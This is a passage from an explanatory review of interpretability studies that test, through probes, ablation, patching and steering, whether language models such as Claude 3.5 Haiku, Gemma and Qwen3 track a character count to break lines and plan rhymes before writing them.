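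Misplaced line breaks after an ablation suggest that the model used the count, but any damage to the activations might cause them, so ablation needs two controls. The first is to remove an equal number of random directions, which should disrupt line breaks much less. Six random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain only about 0.15% of the activations' squared size on average, while the count directions may contain far more, so a fair comparison should also match the amount removed. The second is to check that the ablation leaves unrelated behaviour mostly intact, such as predicting the next word in the middle of a line. Gurnee and colleagues' ablation in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a check of this kind, since it seriously harmed only newline predictions.

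Activation patching replaces information instead of removing it. Suppose the limit is again 20 characters. "The cat sat on the" has 18, so " mat" doesn't fit, but "A cat sat on the" has 16, so " mat" fits exactly. The researcher runs the model on both lines, saves the activations at " the" in the line starting with "A", and inserts them at the same place in the other run. If the model uses the count at that point, " mat" should become more likely. The effect is

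(patched probability − original probability) / (source probability − original probability)

If " mat" has a probability of 10% in the original run, 70% in the source run and 55% after the patch, the patch has moved the model 75% of the way from the original result to the source result. "One cat sat on the" can serve as a control. It also changes the first word but has 18 characters, so patching in its activations should make little difference.

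In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and patching on rhyming couplets. In most models, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the end of the first line, but patching there had almost no effect.

A failed patch can be misleading, though, because the model may hold the same information in several places, or later layers may recompute the true count from the words still on the line. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui replaced the outputs of single attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) and found no measurable effect on the rhyme. When they replaced five heads together, 46% of the second lines switched to the other rhyme, so testing only one head at a time would have missed the mechanism.

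A successful intervention can also mislead. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes steering models towards a new rhyme word throughout a line. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines, but in 1,540 of them it was the first word, and the rhyme never changed. Counting only how often the word appeared would have suggested that the steering controlled the ending. Moon and colleagues found a similar problem with extreme scaling, which reduced one nine-word summary to "S." and another to "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy." Both are much shorter by word count, but the model had stopped writing properly.

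Steering experiments also need a baseline for ordinary randomness. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) compares the changes caused by steering a rhyme with those caused by sampling at a temperature of 1. Steering changed the words before the rhyme more than sampling did in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

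## Does a model use an internal character count to break lines?

In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study that traces the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the lengths of single tokens to the decision to start a new line. Besides reading the count from the activations, they altered several of these steps to see how the model's predictions would change. Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model, and newer ones may break lines differently.

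### The task

The researchers took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and had a program insert new ones at the last word boundary before each line exceeded k characters. They used values of k in multiples of 5 from 15 to 150. With a limit of 40, the first four lines of the Gettysburg Address have 34, 40, 39 and 37 characters. The first line is "Four score and seven years ago our", because adding the next word, "fathers", would bring it to 42.

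At each token of the wrapped text, the model computed a probability for every possible next token. The researchers checked whether it gave a high probability to a newline where the program had put one. The text doesn't state the limit, so the model has to infer it from the earlier lines. Each break shows that the last word fitted and the next would not have. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

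Training text contains many examples of line breaking, because source code, emails, scanned articles and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the mechanism they found may be so clear because Haiku does the task well. Models may not have such a clear mechanism for a rule that rarely appears in training text, such as a ban on one letter.

The "tin" and "aluminum" example from earlier comes from two of their prompts, which both stop partway through a line with a limit of 50 characters:

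- "element with atomic number 50, also called"
- "element with atomic number 13, also called"

Each of these lines has 42 characters so far. "Tin" would bring the first to 46, while "aluminum" would bring the second to 51, so only the second needs a newline.

### From token lengths to a newline

To find the steps, the researchers used features, which are patterns in the activations that a second network has learned to pick out. They traced which features raise or lower which others on the aluminum prompt and found this sequence:

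1. The model adds up token lengths to get the number of characters on the current line. It measures earlier lines in a similar way to get the limit.
2. It compares the two to estimate how many characters are left.
3. It compares that estimate with the length of the word it is likely to write next. If the word doesn't fit, the newline becomes more probable.

Ten features respond to the character count, each over its own range. On the word "called", for example, a feature covering roughly 35 to 55 characters and another covering roughly 45 to 65 were both active. Because the ranges overlap, the relative strength of neighbouring features gives a more precise count than any one feature. The ranges widen as the count rises, so the model's count is less precise for longer lines.

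The researchers also examined the activations without using features. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these 150 averages differ most. Six directions account for 95% of the variance, although the activations have far more dimensions. In these six dimensions, the averages lie in order of count along a twisting curve, a little like a spring.

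A curve lets the model represent all the counts with arrows of similar length, because neighbouring counts differ in direction. If the counts lay on a straight line instead, with each arrow's length proportional to its count, each unit would have to be larger than the noise in the activations to keep 42 distinct from 43, so the arrow for 150 would have to be very long.

A linear probe can still read the character count from Haiku's activations after layer 1 (the layers are numbered from 0), with an R² of 0.985. Under the previous section's rough assumptions about token lengths, a predictor that only counted the tokens on each line would score about 0.96, so the probe does only slightly better.

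The way the model builds its count is better evidence that it counts characters. Five attention heads in the first layer produce an initial estimate by looking back at the last newline and at some of the tokens since. In effect, they multiply the number of tokens by about four, the average token length, then adjust the result if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. The output of these five heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and adding heads from the second layer, for 11 in all, raises this to 0.97. So the model does use the token count, which could mislead a researcher about a probe, but it also corrects for the actual lengths of the tokens.

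The estimate is still approximate after layer 1. When the researchers trained probes to choose among the 150 possible counts at that point, the typical error was about five characters, which is the difference in length between "tin" and "aluminum". The next few layers sharpen the estimate.

### How the model compares the count with the limit

The model stores each earlier line's width at the newline that ends it, and the current line's character count at the current token. An attention head can compare the two because it scores how well the current token matches each earlier token and takes most of its information from the best matches.

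Gurnee and colleagues report that, in the activations, the direction for a character count and the direction for a line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. They found a head whose weights rotate both sets of directions so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, at a similarity of about 1. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier newline when the current line is a little short of the limit, whatever that limit is. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such alignment.

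One of these boundary heads can't distinguish all the distances from the limit on its own, because its output is similar with five characters left and with 17. The model uses several, each tuned to a different distance, and their combined output distinguishes them all.

Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. The researchers derived this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one place that needed a newline and one that didn't, it ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. Some errors came from cases where the model expected the wrong word.

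Haiku seems to break lines based mainly on the most likely next word, whereas an internal filter would check every candidate token. Gurnee and colleagues compared the model's probabilities at the end of a line with those for the same text without line breaks, and found that the two distributions were quite different. A filter that only shifted probability from overlong words to the newline would have left the probabilities of the other words unchanged.

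### What happens when researchers change the count

All of this could still describe information that the model computes but doesn't use, so the researchers intervened in three ways.

In the first experiment, the ablation mentioned earlier, the researchers removed from one early layer the directions that vary most with the character count. This seriously harmed only newline predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

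They then replaced the count instead of deleting it. At the end of the aluminum prompt, where the true count is 42, they changed the activations h to

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ_c is the average of the activations at all tokens with a count of c. They made this change in three adjacent early layers and also adjusted the count at the previous word, so that the two would agree. If the model uses the count, a lower value should make room for "aluminum" and a higher one should not. Replacing only the part of the activations in the six count dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar replacement of the estimate of characters left also changed the probability of a newline.

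The third test used ordinary text. The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads also respond to the string "@@". In files that record changes to code, this string marks a point from which one could reasonably measure a line's length. They inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one then also attended to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline properly.

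For comparison, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same places. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the top prediction, but a few, nearly all related to code, disrupted that prediction substantially. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the newline's probability more. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the researchers predicted the error from what they knew about the heads. The results are also evidence against an outside program doing the counting, since it would count "@@" as two characters like any other pair.

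### Why the other routes can't explain the result

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the text and read the probabilities the model gave for the next token, so there were no drafts to discard or repair and the model had no opportunity to write out a count. A filter would act only after the model had computed those probabilities, and the researchers measured and changed activations from earlier in the computation.

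The model computes the next token the same way whether a researcher or the model itself wrote the earlier text. The mechanism should therefore also work under plain sampling, at least on text that resembles the test prose.

The earlier lines still show the limit, though, so these experiments test whether a model can infer a width from examples and apply it, not whether it can obey an instruction such as "write lines of at most 20 characters". Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how Haiku combines several earlier lines into one limit. It might use the longest line so far or give more weight to recent ones. They also did not study how it handles several plausible next words of different lengths.

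The researchers began with probes and patching and made little progress. They later realised they had trained probes for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model keeps separate. They also hadn't expected to find the width only at the newlines. If a probe fails to find a count, it may therefore have been trained on the wrong quantity or applied in the wrong place.

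### Do open models have the same count?

In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky repeated parts of the study on models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline at the places where the program had put one. They also trained a linear probe for the count at each layer of seven models. These are the results for six of them:

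| Model | Breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Layer of the best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (all Gemma 3 models tested) | 0.491 | 18 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all GPT-2 models tested) | 0.363 | 6 |

Models other than Haiku can also break lines, and the ability doesn't depend only on size. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicted 19.7% of the breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech attributes this gap to differences in the training data, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

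The best probes in the open models come from layers 3 to 18, whereas Haiku's come from the first two. In most of the open models, three directions capture nearly all the variance, compared with six in Haiku. In Llama 3.1 8B, three directions capture 97.1%. As in Haiku, the averages for successive counts lie along a curve, and individual features respond to particular ranges of the count.

These results are weaker evidence of a character count than those of the Haiku study. All the probe scores are below the roughly 0.96 that counting tokens would achieve on the earlier assumptions, so the models may have only a rough estimate of their position. The scores also don't match behaviour very well. Gemma-3-4B has a much lower probe score than Pythia-160m, yet it belongs to a family that predicted far more of the breaks. The accuracy figures don't penalise newlines in the wrong places, so a model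 that predicted a newline at every token would score 100%.

Because every line has the same limit of 150 characters, the number of characters left is always 150 minus the count, so a probe can't tell which of the two the model represents. In the stronger models, the curve also completes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the chosen width. It might also take about 155 characters in text with a different width, or the turn might reflect only the range of counts in the data. T-Tech describes the probe results as correlational, and the project did not change any activations to see whether the line breaks would move.

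### What changes when a model gets better at breaking lines?

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran causal tests on one of these open models, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They wrapped 300 web documents at widths of up to 300 characters and recorded where the model first predicted a newline on each line. A break was too early if the next word would still have fitted, and they measured the error as the number of characters left before the limit after adding that word.

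The base model's average error, 13.5 characters, was larger than its typical error. About two thirds of its breaks were valid, but some of the others came 40 to more than 100 characters too early, which raised the average.

To test whether the model uses its character count, the researchers removed the three directions at layer 5 that vary most with that count. On lines of 150 characters, the error rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had no effect. The other open-model study lacked this kind of causal evidence.

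They then trained the model in two ways. Both added a small set of trainable weights to layers 0 to 5 and left the original weights unchanged. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned to predict the next token of wrapped text, including the newlines. In the other method, which they call geometric supervision, the training signal came only from the activations at layer 5, not from the model's predictions. A program calculated the true character count v at each token, and training moved the average activations for each count towards a point on an ideal spiral:

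u_v = (cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T), with T = 155

The first two coordinates go round a circle as the count rises, and the third increases steadily. The last column below shows how closely the model's activations followed the spiral on counts from 20 to 150:

| Model | Average error | Fit to the ideal spiral (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.5 characters | 0.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.6 characters | 0.73 |
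| Geometric supervision | 7.3 characters | 0.93 |

Training the internal count improved the model's line breaks even though the training never rewarded correct newlines. This supports the view that the count, or something closely tied to it, affects where the model breaks lines. The training also slightly reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test, from 65.4% to 62.5%.

The shape of the spiral seems to matter less than the correct counts. When Todd and colleagues trained a single direction to give the count as a plain number, the error was 7.9 characters, almost as low as with the spiral. Even training the spiral into three random directions reduced the error to 10.6 characters.

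The table also shows that a sharper spiral doesn't guarantee better line breaks. Ordinary fine-tuning improved line breaking most but hardly changed the spiral. To test the connection directly, the researchers patched the three spiral coordinates from each trained model into the base model. Either patch lowered the error only from 13.5 to 12.9, about a tenth of the improvement from geometric supervision and less than a tenth of that from ordinary fine-tuning.

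The improvement may still be related to the count. The three spiral coordinates differ from the three directions in the ablation. Removing the spiral coordinates from the base model had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, so the model seems to get most of its count from elsewhere in the activations. Patching better values into those coordinates would therefore probably not help much at those widths.

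Broader patches restored much of the improvement. The researchers patched the directions in which the base model and the geometrically trained model differed most. At layer 5, they needed 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions to recover 68% of the gain, and 64 dimensions recovered none of it. At layers 14 to 20, 64 dimensions recovered about as much as 1,024 had at layer 5. From layer 8 onwards, 64 dimensions recovered almost all of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The benefit of training therefore passes through the activations, but it is spread well beyond the three coordinates that training targeted.

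The base model already used a character count before ordinary fine-tuning, since removing the count damaged its line breaks. Fine-tuning helped most in texts with only one to three earlier lines, where the average error fell from 32.9 characters to 6.8. It reduced the number of mistakes less, with the share of breaks that came too early falling only from 33.9% to 29.9%. With so few lines to go on, the base model may not yet treat the text as wrapped and may predict a newline only at the end of a paragraph. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model to infer the line width sooner, more than it taught it to count better. The study doesn't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern of errors better than more accurate counting does.

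If training raises a model's compliance with a formal constraint, the improvement alone doesn't show that the model has learned to track the constraint, because it may have started to use a count it already had.

### Breaking lines is easier than filling them

In all the experiments so far, someone else had chosen the words, and the model only had to decide whether the next one fitted. The first four lines of the Gettysburg Address vary from 34 to 40 characters, but all count as correct because each ends at the last word that fits. By contrast, every line in rs1n's *Super Metroid* guide had to have exactly 75 characters.

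In the cat sentence, breaking after "The cat sat on the" is correct if the line can have at most 20 characters, but wrong if it must have exactly 20. To fill the line exactly, the model must choose "a" over "the" early, as described in the first section, and an accurate count alone doesn't lead it to do that.

Haiku does use length to predict words in one situation, which is just after a line break. If a line ends several characters early, the next word must have been too long for the gap. Gurnee and colleagues found features that respond to the size of that gap and help the model predict the next word. To choose words that make a line end at the margin, the model would have to use length before the break.

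Writing to a set length seems to be much harder for models than breaking lines. Only 7.0% of first drafts by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 met Retkowski and Waibel's target of 150 characters. In the study by Todd and colleagues, the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B put about two thirds of its line breaks in valid places. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in other ways, including how the model learns the limit.

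The closest study of writing to a set length measures length in words instead of characters. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For targets of up to ten words, almost all the sentences were exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still less than four words.

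To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers paired prompts that asked for sentences with the same final word but different lengths, such as 10 and 14 words. They stopped the longer sentence just before its tenth word and patched in activations from the 10-word prompt, one layer at a time. They did this separately at two tokens, the number in the prompt and the "-word" that follows it. At "-word", patching a layer between about 4 and 18 made the final word, "telescope", much more likely to come next. After layer 18 the effect almost disappeared, which suggests that the target has been passed to later tokens by then.

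Three attention heads at layer 18 take information from the "-word" token, and their combined output grows as the sentence approaches its target length. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. They match the current position with the target much as Haiku's boundary heads match the character count with the line width.

The same heads also seem to handle lengths that the prompt doesn't state. In one experiment, the model was given two random strings of equal length and predicted that a third would end at about the same length. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with those from shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end sooner. The heads also represented stated and inferred lengths similarly. This makes it more plausible that a model could apply a stated line width with the same kind of mechanism that Haiku uses for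 an inferred one, although nobody has shown this for characters per line.

The sentence task is closer to composition than line breaking is, because the model chooses its own words and has to reach a given word at the right point. For the patching test, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model began both sentences with the same words, up to the point where the shorter one should end, so the target length had not affected any of those words. The test therefore shows how the model detects when to write "telescope", but not whether it chose the preceding words to reach the target length.

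Evidence that a model chooses words to fit the line's width would have to come from earlier in the line. If researchers changed the model's internal character count after "The cat sat on", when it could still choose "a" or "the", a model that was fitting words to the width should change its choice. None of these studies ran such a test on lines with an exact number of characters.

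## Does a model hold a rhyme internally before it writes the line?

Researchers have used rhyme to test whether a model chooses words early in a line to fit the line's ending. A rhyme determines how the last word must sound but doesn't dictate the words before it.

In the usual task, a researcher supplies the first line of a couplet and the model writes the second. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, looking for an animal that rhymes with "grab it" only when it reached the last word. It could have planned, choosing "rabbit" before it wrote "His" and then writing a comparison that leads to it. Or it could have kept track of the required sound as it wrote the line and chosen the word later.

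All of these accounts describe internal processes. Even an improvising model has to use information in its activations about the sound of "grab it" to pick the last word. Evidence against planning is therefore not evidence that a filter, discarded drafts or a written list of rhymes produced the couplet.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced which features led the model Haiku to end the second line of a couplet with "rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated these candidates, which later made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

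The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token of the prompt at a time. This affected the last word only at the newline token.

The candidate rhymes also affected the words before them in the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which raised the probability of "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote different words leading up to "habit". Maar and colleagues quote the example "His hunger was a powerful habit".

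When the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. For instance, after a first line about moonlight, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

Injection is weaker evidence than suppression, though. Given a first line ending in "Claude" and an injected "green", the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which doesn't rhyme. Suppression removes features that the model activated on its own, so it reveals more about how the model normally works.

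Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their method missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. They report the token-by-token test for one poem, and outsiders can't repeat it because Haiku's weights are not public.

### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night". To steer a model from one family to another, they computed

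v = 1.5 × (average activations for the new family − average activations for the old one)

and added v to the activations at one token. For each family, they sampled 50 second lines for each of 20 first lines that they had not used to compute v.

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. But steering would also work on a model that improvises its rhymes. If steering makes the model's representation of "brick" resemble that of a word that rhymes with "pain", the model will use the wrong sound when it attends to "brick" from the end of the second line, and may write "rain".

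A second test addresses planning more directly. The researchers took second lines that a model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. Without the first line, the model should favor the "-ick" rhyme family only if the remaining words lead there. Every model returned to the original family more often than chance. Lines written under steering toward a new family led to that family about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

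This is fairly good evidence that the earlier words help to set up the rhyme, but a shared subject could produce some of the same effect. "Night", "light" and "bright" all rhyme and are related in meaning. A first line about the night makes a second line about darkness more likely, and that line may well end in "light" even if the model didn't track the rhyme before reaching the last word. Steering towards "-ight" could therefore change the subject as well as the sound. This explanation is less plausible for rhyme families such as "-oat" and "-it", so comparing families would help to separate the effect of subject from that of rhyme.

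The model may also start setting up the rhyme late in the line. In the "brick" couplet, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain" and left the first four words unchanged. The researchers traced this and three similar cases in Gemma-2-9B to two attention heads. Replacing only these heads' outputs with their outputs under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect on the next token. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they make a significant difference at only a few positions, usually near the end.

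Steering at the newline was much less reliable than steering at the last word. It had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and even there it worked slightly less well. Gemma-3-27B still planned well when the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to either the last word or the newline alone, but it could no longer rhyme well when they blocked both. The two positions therefore seem to act partly as backups for each other.

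The newline in these two models may mostly encode a sound rather than a specific word. When the researchers tried to steer between "night" and "light", two words in the same rhyme family, they changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B. Steering between families had a stronger effect in both models. Haiku's separate features for "rabbit" and "habit" would be a more specific plan.

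### In Qwen3, the rhyme arrives late

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen looked for both forward and backward planning, so a plan for a rhyme also had to shape the words leading up to the rhyme. They studied five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest completed about 60% of couplets with a perfect rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels counted as a rhyme.

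The researchers traced features in up to 100 couplets per model, using only couplets that had rhymed. In the larger models, they found a consistent sequence:

1. The model starts the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. Partway through, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse become active.
3. These features make the model attend to the end of the first line, where features for its sound are active.
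4. Similar sound features then become active in the second line and make a rhyming word more likely.

In one example, the line "Hope flickers where the shadows laid" follows a first line ending in "stayed". The "-ayed" features appear only when the second line is about half written. This is close to improvisation, although the model prepares for the rhyme a few words before the end of the line.

To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the sound features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but those changes may not have made the new rhyme easier to reach.

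The researchers checked this by removing the last word from two versions of each second line, one written normally and one under steering. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each version, though it should have done so more often for the steered version if that line had been written towards the new rhyme. Without steering, the model completed even the steered version with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

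The model produced the original rhyme almost every time when it continued from the normal version. This rate is not a fair comparison, because the researchers had selected couplets in which the model had already rhymed when continuing from exactly those words.

The 8B and 14B models showed small signs of planning. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". In prose, Qwen3-14B could also plan for the word after next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", it usually wrote "an", and features for "accountant" contributed to that choice. The model can evidently do this and still write most of a line of verse without regard to its rhyme.

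### What a probe can read at the newline and what the model uses

Ma and Rui tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the newline, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for testing. As a negative control, they trained similar probes on ordinary text to predict tokens further and further ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

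In the couplets, the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but the probes predicted it far better. They predicted it better from the newline than from the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was clearly above zero in the largest models, but not in those with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

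With probes alone, the researchers might have concluded that large models in all three families store their rhyme at the newline. Patching gave a different result. They patched activations between pairs of prompts whose first lines called for different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear". These are the shares of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they patched every layer at one token:

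| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching a single layer shows that the rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B moves from the last word to the newline. Patching works at the last word up to about layer 30 and at the newline after that, with a peak success rate of 63% at layer 33 (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and their individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%.

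They attribute the move to the five attention heads mentioned earlier, in layers 28 and 30. To isolate that route, they used path patching. They first changed only the last word's activations and recorded each head's resulting output at the newline. They then ran the original prompt and substituted only those outputs. Substituting the outputs of the five heads switched the rhyme in 57% of lines, about 90% of the 63% peak. Random sets of heads had no effect.

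In the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, a probe could read the rhyme from the activations at the newline, but changing those activations had almost no effect. Ma and Rui suggest passive copying by attention as one explanation. The newline comes immediately after the first line, so if the model attends strongly to the nearby rhyme word, some of that word's information ends up in the newline's activations. The model may never use this copy when producing later tokens, because it can get the sound from the rhyme word itself.

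The probe could also succeed without the model having chosen a rhyme. Anyone who knows that the first line ends in "fright" can guess that the second may end in "night", so the probe may only be detecting a trace of "fright" that the model has passively copied forward. The negative control can't exclude this, because ordinary text usually has no earlier word that narrows down the token eight places later. The control shows only that long-range prediction is specific to couplets.

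The patches at the newline may also have failed because the models could still get the original sound from the last word. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the last word in Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, as Maar and colleagues did in Gemma-3-27B. If the models could still rhyme, the copy of the sound at the newline would be a usable backup.

Even the positive result in Gemma-3-27B concerns only the line's ending. In the examples that Ma and Rui print, the second line starts with the same three words, such as "and hoped that", before and after patching. Patching changes the rhyme, but this doesn't show that the model chose earlier words to suit it. Better evidence on that point comes from Maar and colleagues, who found that steering the same model at the newline and steering it at the last word had similar effects on the words before the rhyme.

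### A stress test on small models

In September 2026, Éric Jacopin published *Planning or Improvisation?*, an attempt to reproduce the newline result from Haiku in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. He used short poems that stopped just before the final rhyme and steered at each token in turn, trying 444 combinations of poem and injected rhyme. In 247 of them, steering at some position made the injected word much more likely. That position was always the last token of the prompt, never a newline.

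The location of the largest effect is weak evidence of planning on its own, because any change at the last token acts directly on the next prediction. When Jacopin injected random features instead, their largest effect was also usually at the last token, though it was much smaller.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme also leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin ended the prompt at a newline, steered there and let the model write the whole last line. The experiment produced 8,640 lines, including unsteered ones, and steering did not redirect the rhyme. Instead, the injected word nearly always appeared at the start of the line. For example, the typical line "Around the beach he soon found out" starts with the injected word, "around", but still ends with the poem's own rhyme.

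This also made the results easy to misread. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma-2-2B, 21 ended in the target rhyme without steering and 38 with it, but some of those lines had only repeated the injected word. When Jacopin excluded lines in which the injected word occurred before the last word, the counts were 20 without steering and 4 with it.

All of these tests depend on picking the right features, so Jacopin also patched the newline's activations directly. He used pairs of poems that were identical up to the newline except for the word just before it, which set a different rhyme. Patching every layer switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as about 1.4%. The newline's activations differed between the two poems, so they contained some information about the rhyme word,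 but Gemma-2-2B did not use it for the rhyme.

This is strong evidence against a plan at the newline in Gemma-2-2B. It is weaker for the other three models, because Jacopin did not run the patching test on them. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, rarely rhymed on the kind of poem the test needs. An important difference from Anthropic's steering tests is that Jacopin chose features by the words they make more likely, whereas Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a finished rhyme. The features he suppressed were inactive at the position where steering worked, so he never tested the effect of removing an active plan from a small model. He calls his result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation".

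The study also revises Jacopin's own earlier claims. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reported that small models commit to a rhyme early and that attention heads carry the commitment forward without correction. The later study notes that steering in that work was effective at the last token of the prompt, where an improvising model would also respond. Three rhyme features that the earlier code had reported as active there were completely inactive when Jacopin measured them at the correct point in the network.

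### Why the studies disagree

The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest when they are compared model by model. Using different methods, Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui both found that the newline matters in Gemma-3-27B, and neither found a strong effect at the newline in any Qwen3 or Llama model. This is consistent with the circuits in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where Qwen3 gets the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. Jacopin did not test any model in which others had found a plan at the newline.

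Size explains only part of the difference, since the newline matters in Gemma-2-9B but not in the larger Gemma-3-12B or Llama 3.1 70B. The rest is more likely to come from architecture or training than from tokenization, though no study has identified the cause. Qwen3 and Llama merge a comma and the following newline into one token, while Gemma keeps them apart. But the example prompts that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end of the first line, and the Qwen3 and Llama models they tested still responded weakly at the newline.

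Lindsey and colleagues could steer Haiku only at the newline, but steering open models works best at the last word. Both results could be correct, because the Haiku experiment used features for whole words such as "rabbit", while the open-model experiments mostly changed the sound. Haiku may hold the sound at the last word and its candidate words at the newline.

The findings conflict most sharply over Qwen3. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in the models they tested, including Qwen3, while Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the 14B model seldom plans far ahead. Their tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues delete the first line, so their test can detect even a slight tendency of the remaining words to lead to the rhyme, but it can also pick up a shared subject. Hanna and Ameisen keep steering the model towards the new rhyme while they compare the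 two versions of the line. If that steering already largely determines the last word, a small contribution from the earlier words would be hard to detect.

Researchers' choices about which results to analyse or report can make a mechanism look more general and regular than it is. Hanna and Ameisen analysed only couplets that rhymed, and Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Maar and colleagues report steering at the layer and position where it worked best. Such choices don't explain why Ma and Rui found an effect at the newline in Gemma-3-27B and almost none in Llama 3.1 70B, because Ma and Rui used the same procedure on both models.

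Running one study's method on another's models could settle several of these points:

| Open question | Method | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Did the stress test find nothing because its models were small? | Patching the newline between poems that differ only in the rhyme word | Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B |
| Does Qwen3 write towards its rhyme? | Both tests of the words before the rhyme, on the same lines | Qwen3-14B |
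| Is the newline in Gemma-3-27B holding a sound or a word? | Tracing features back from a finished rhyme | Gemma-3-27B |
| Does Haiku also use the last word of the first line? | Patching that word and the newline separately | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The first experiment is the most practical, since patching requires no additional training. If patching switched the rhyme in Gemma-2-9B, the null result in Gemma-2-2B would probably reflect the model's size. If it failed in both 9B and 27B, where the other methods succeeded, the patching method would need re-examining. Tracing features in Gemma-3-27B would take much more work, because it requires a suitable second network to pick out the model's features. Only Anthropic can run the Haiku experiment.

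## Which set of experiments would separate the explanations?

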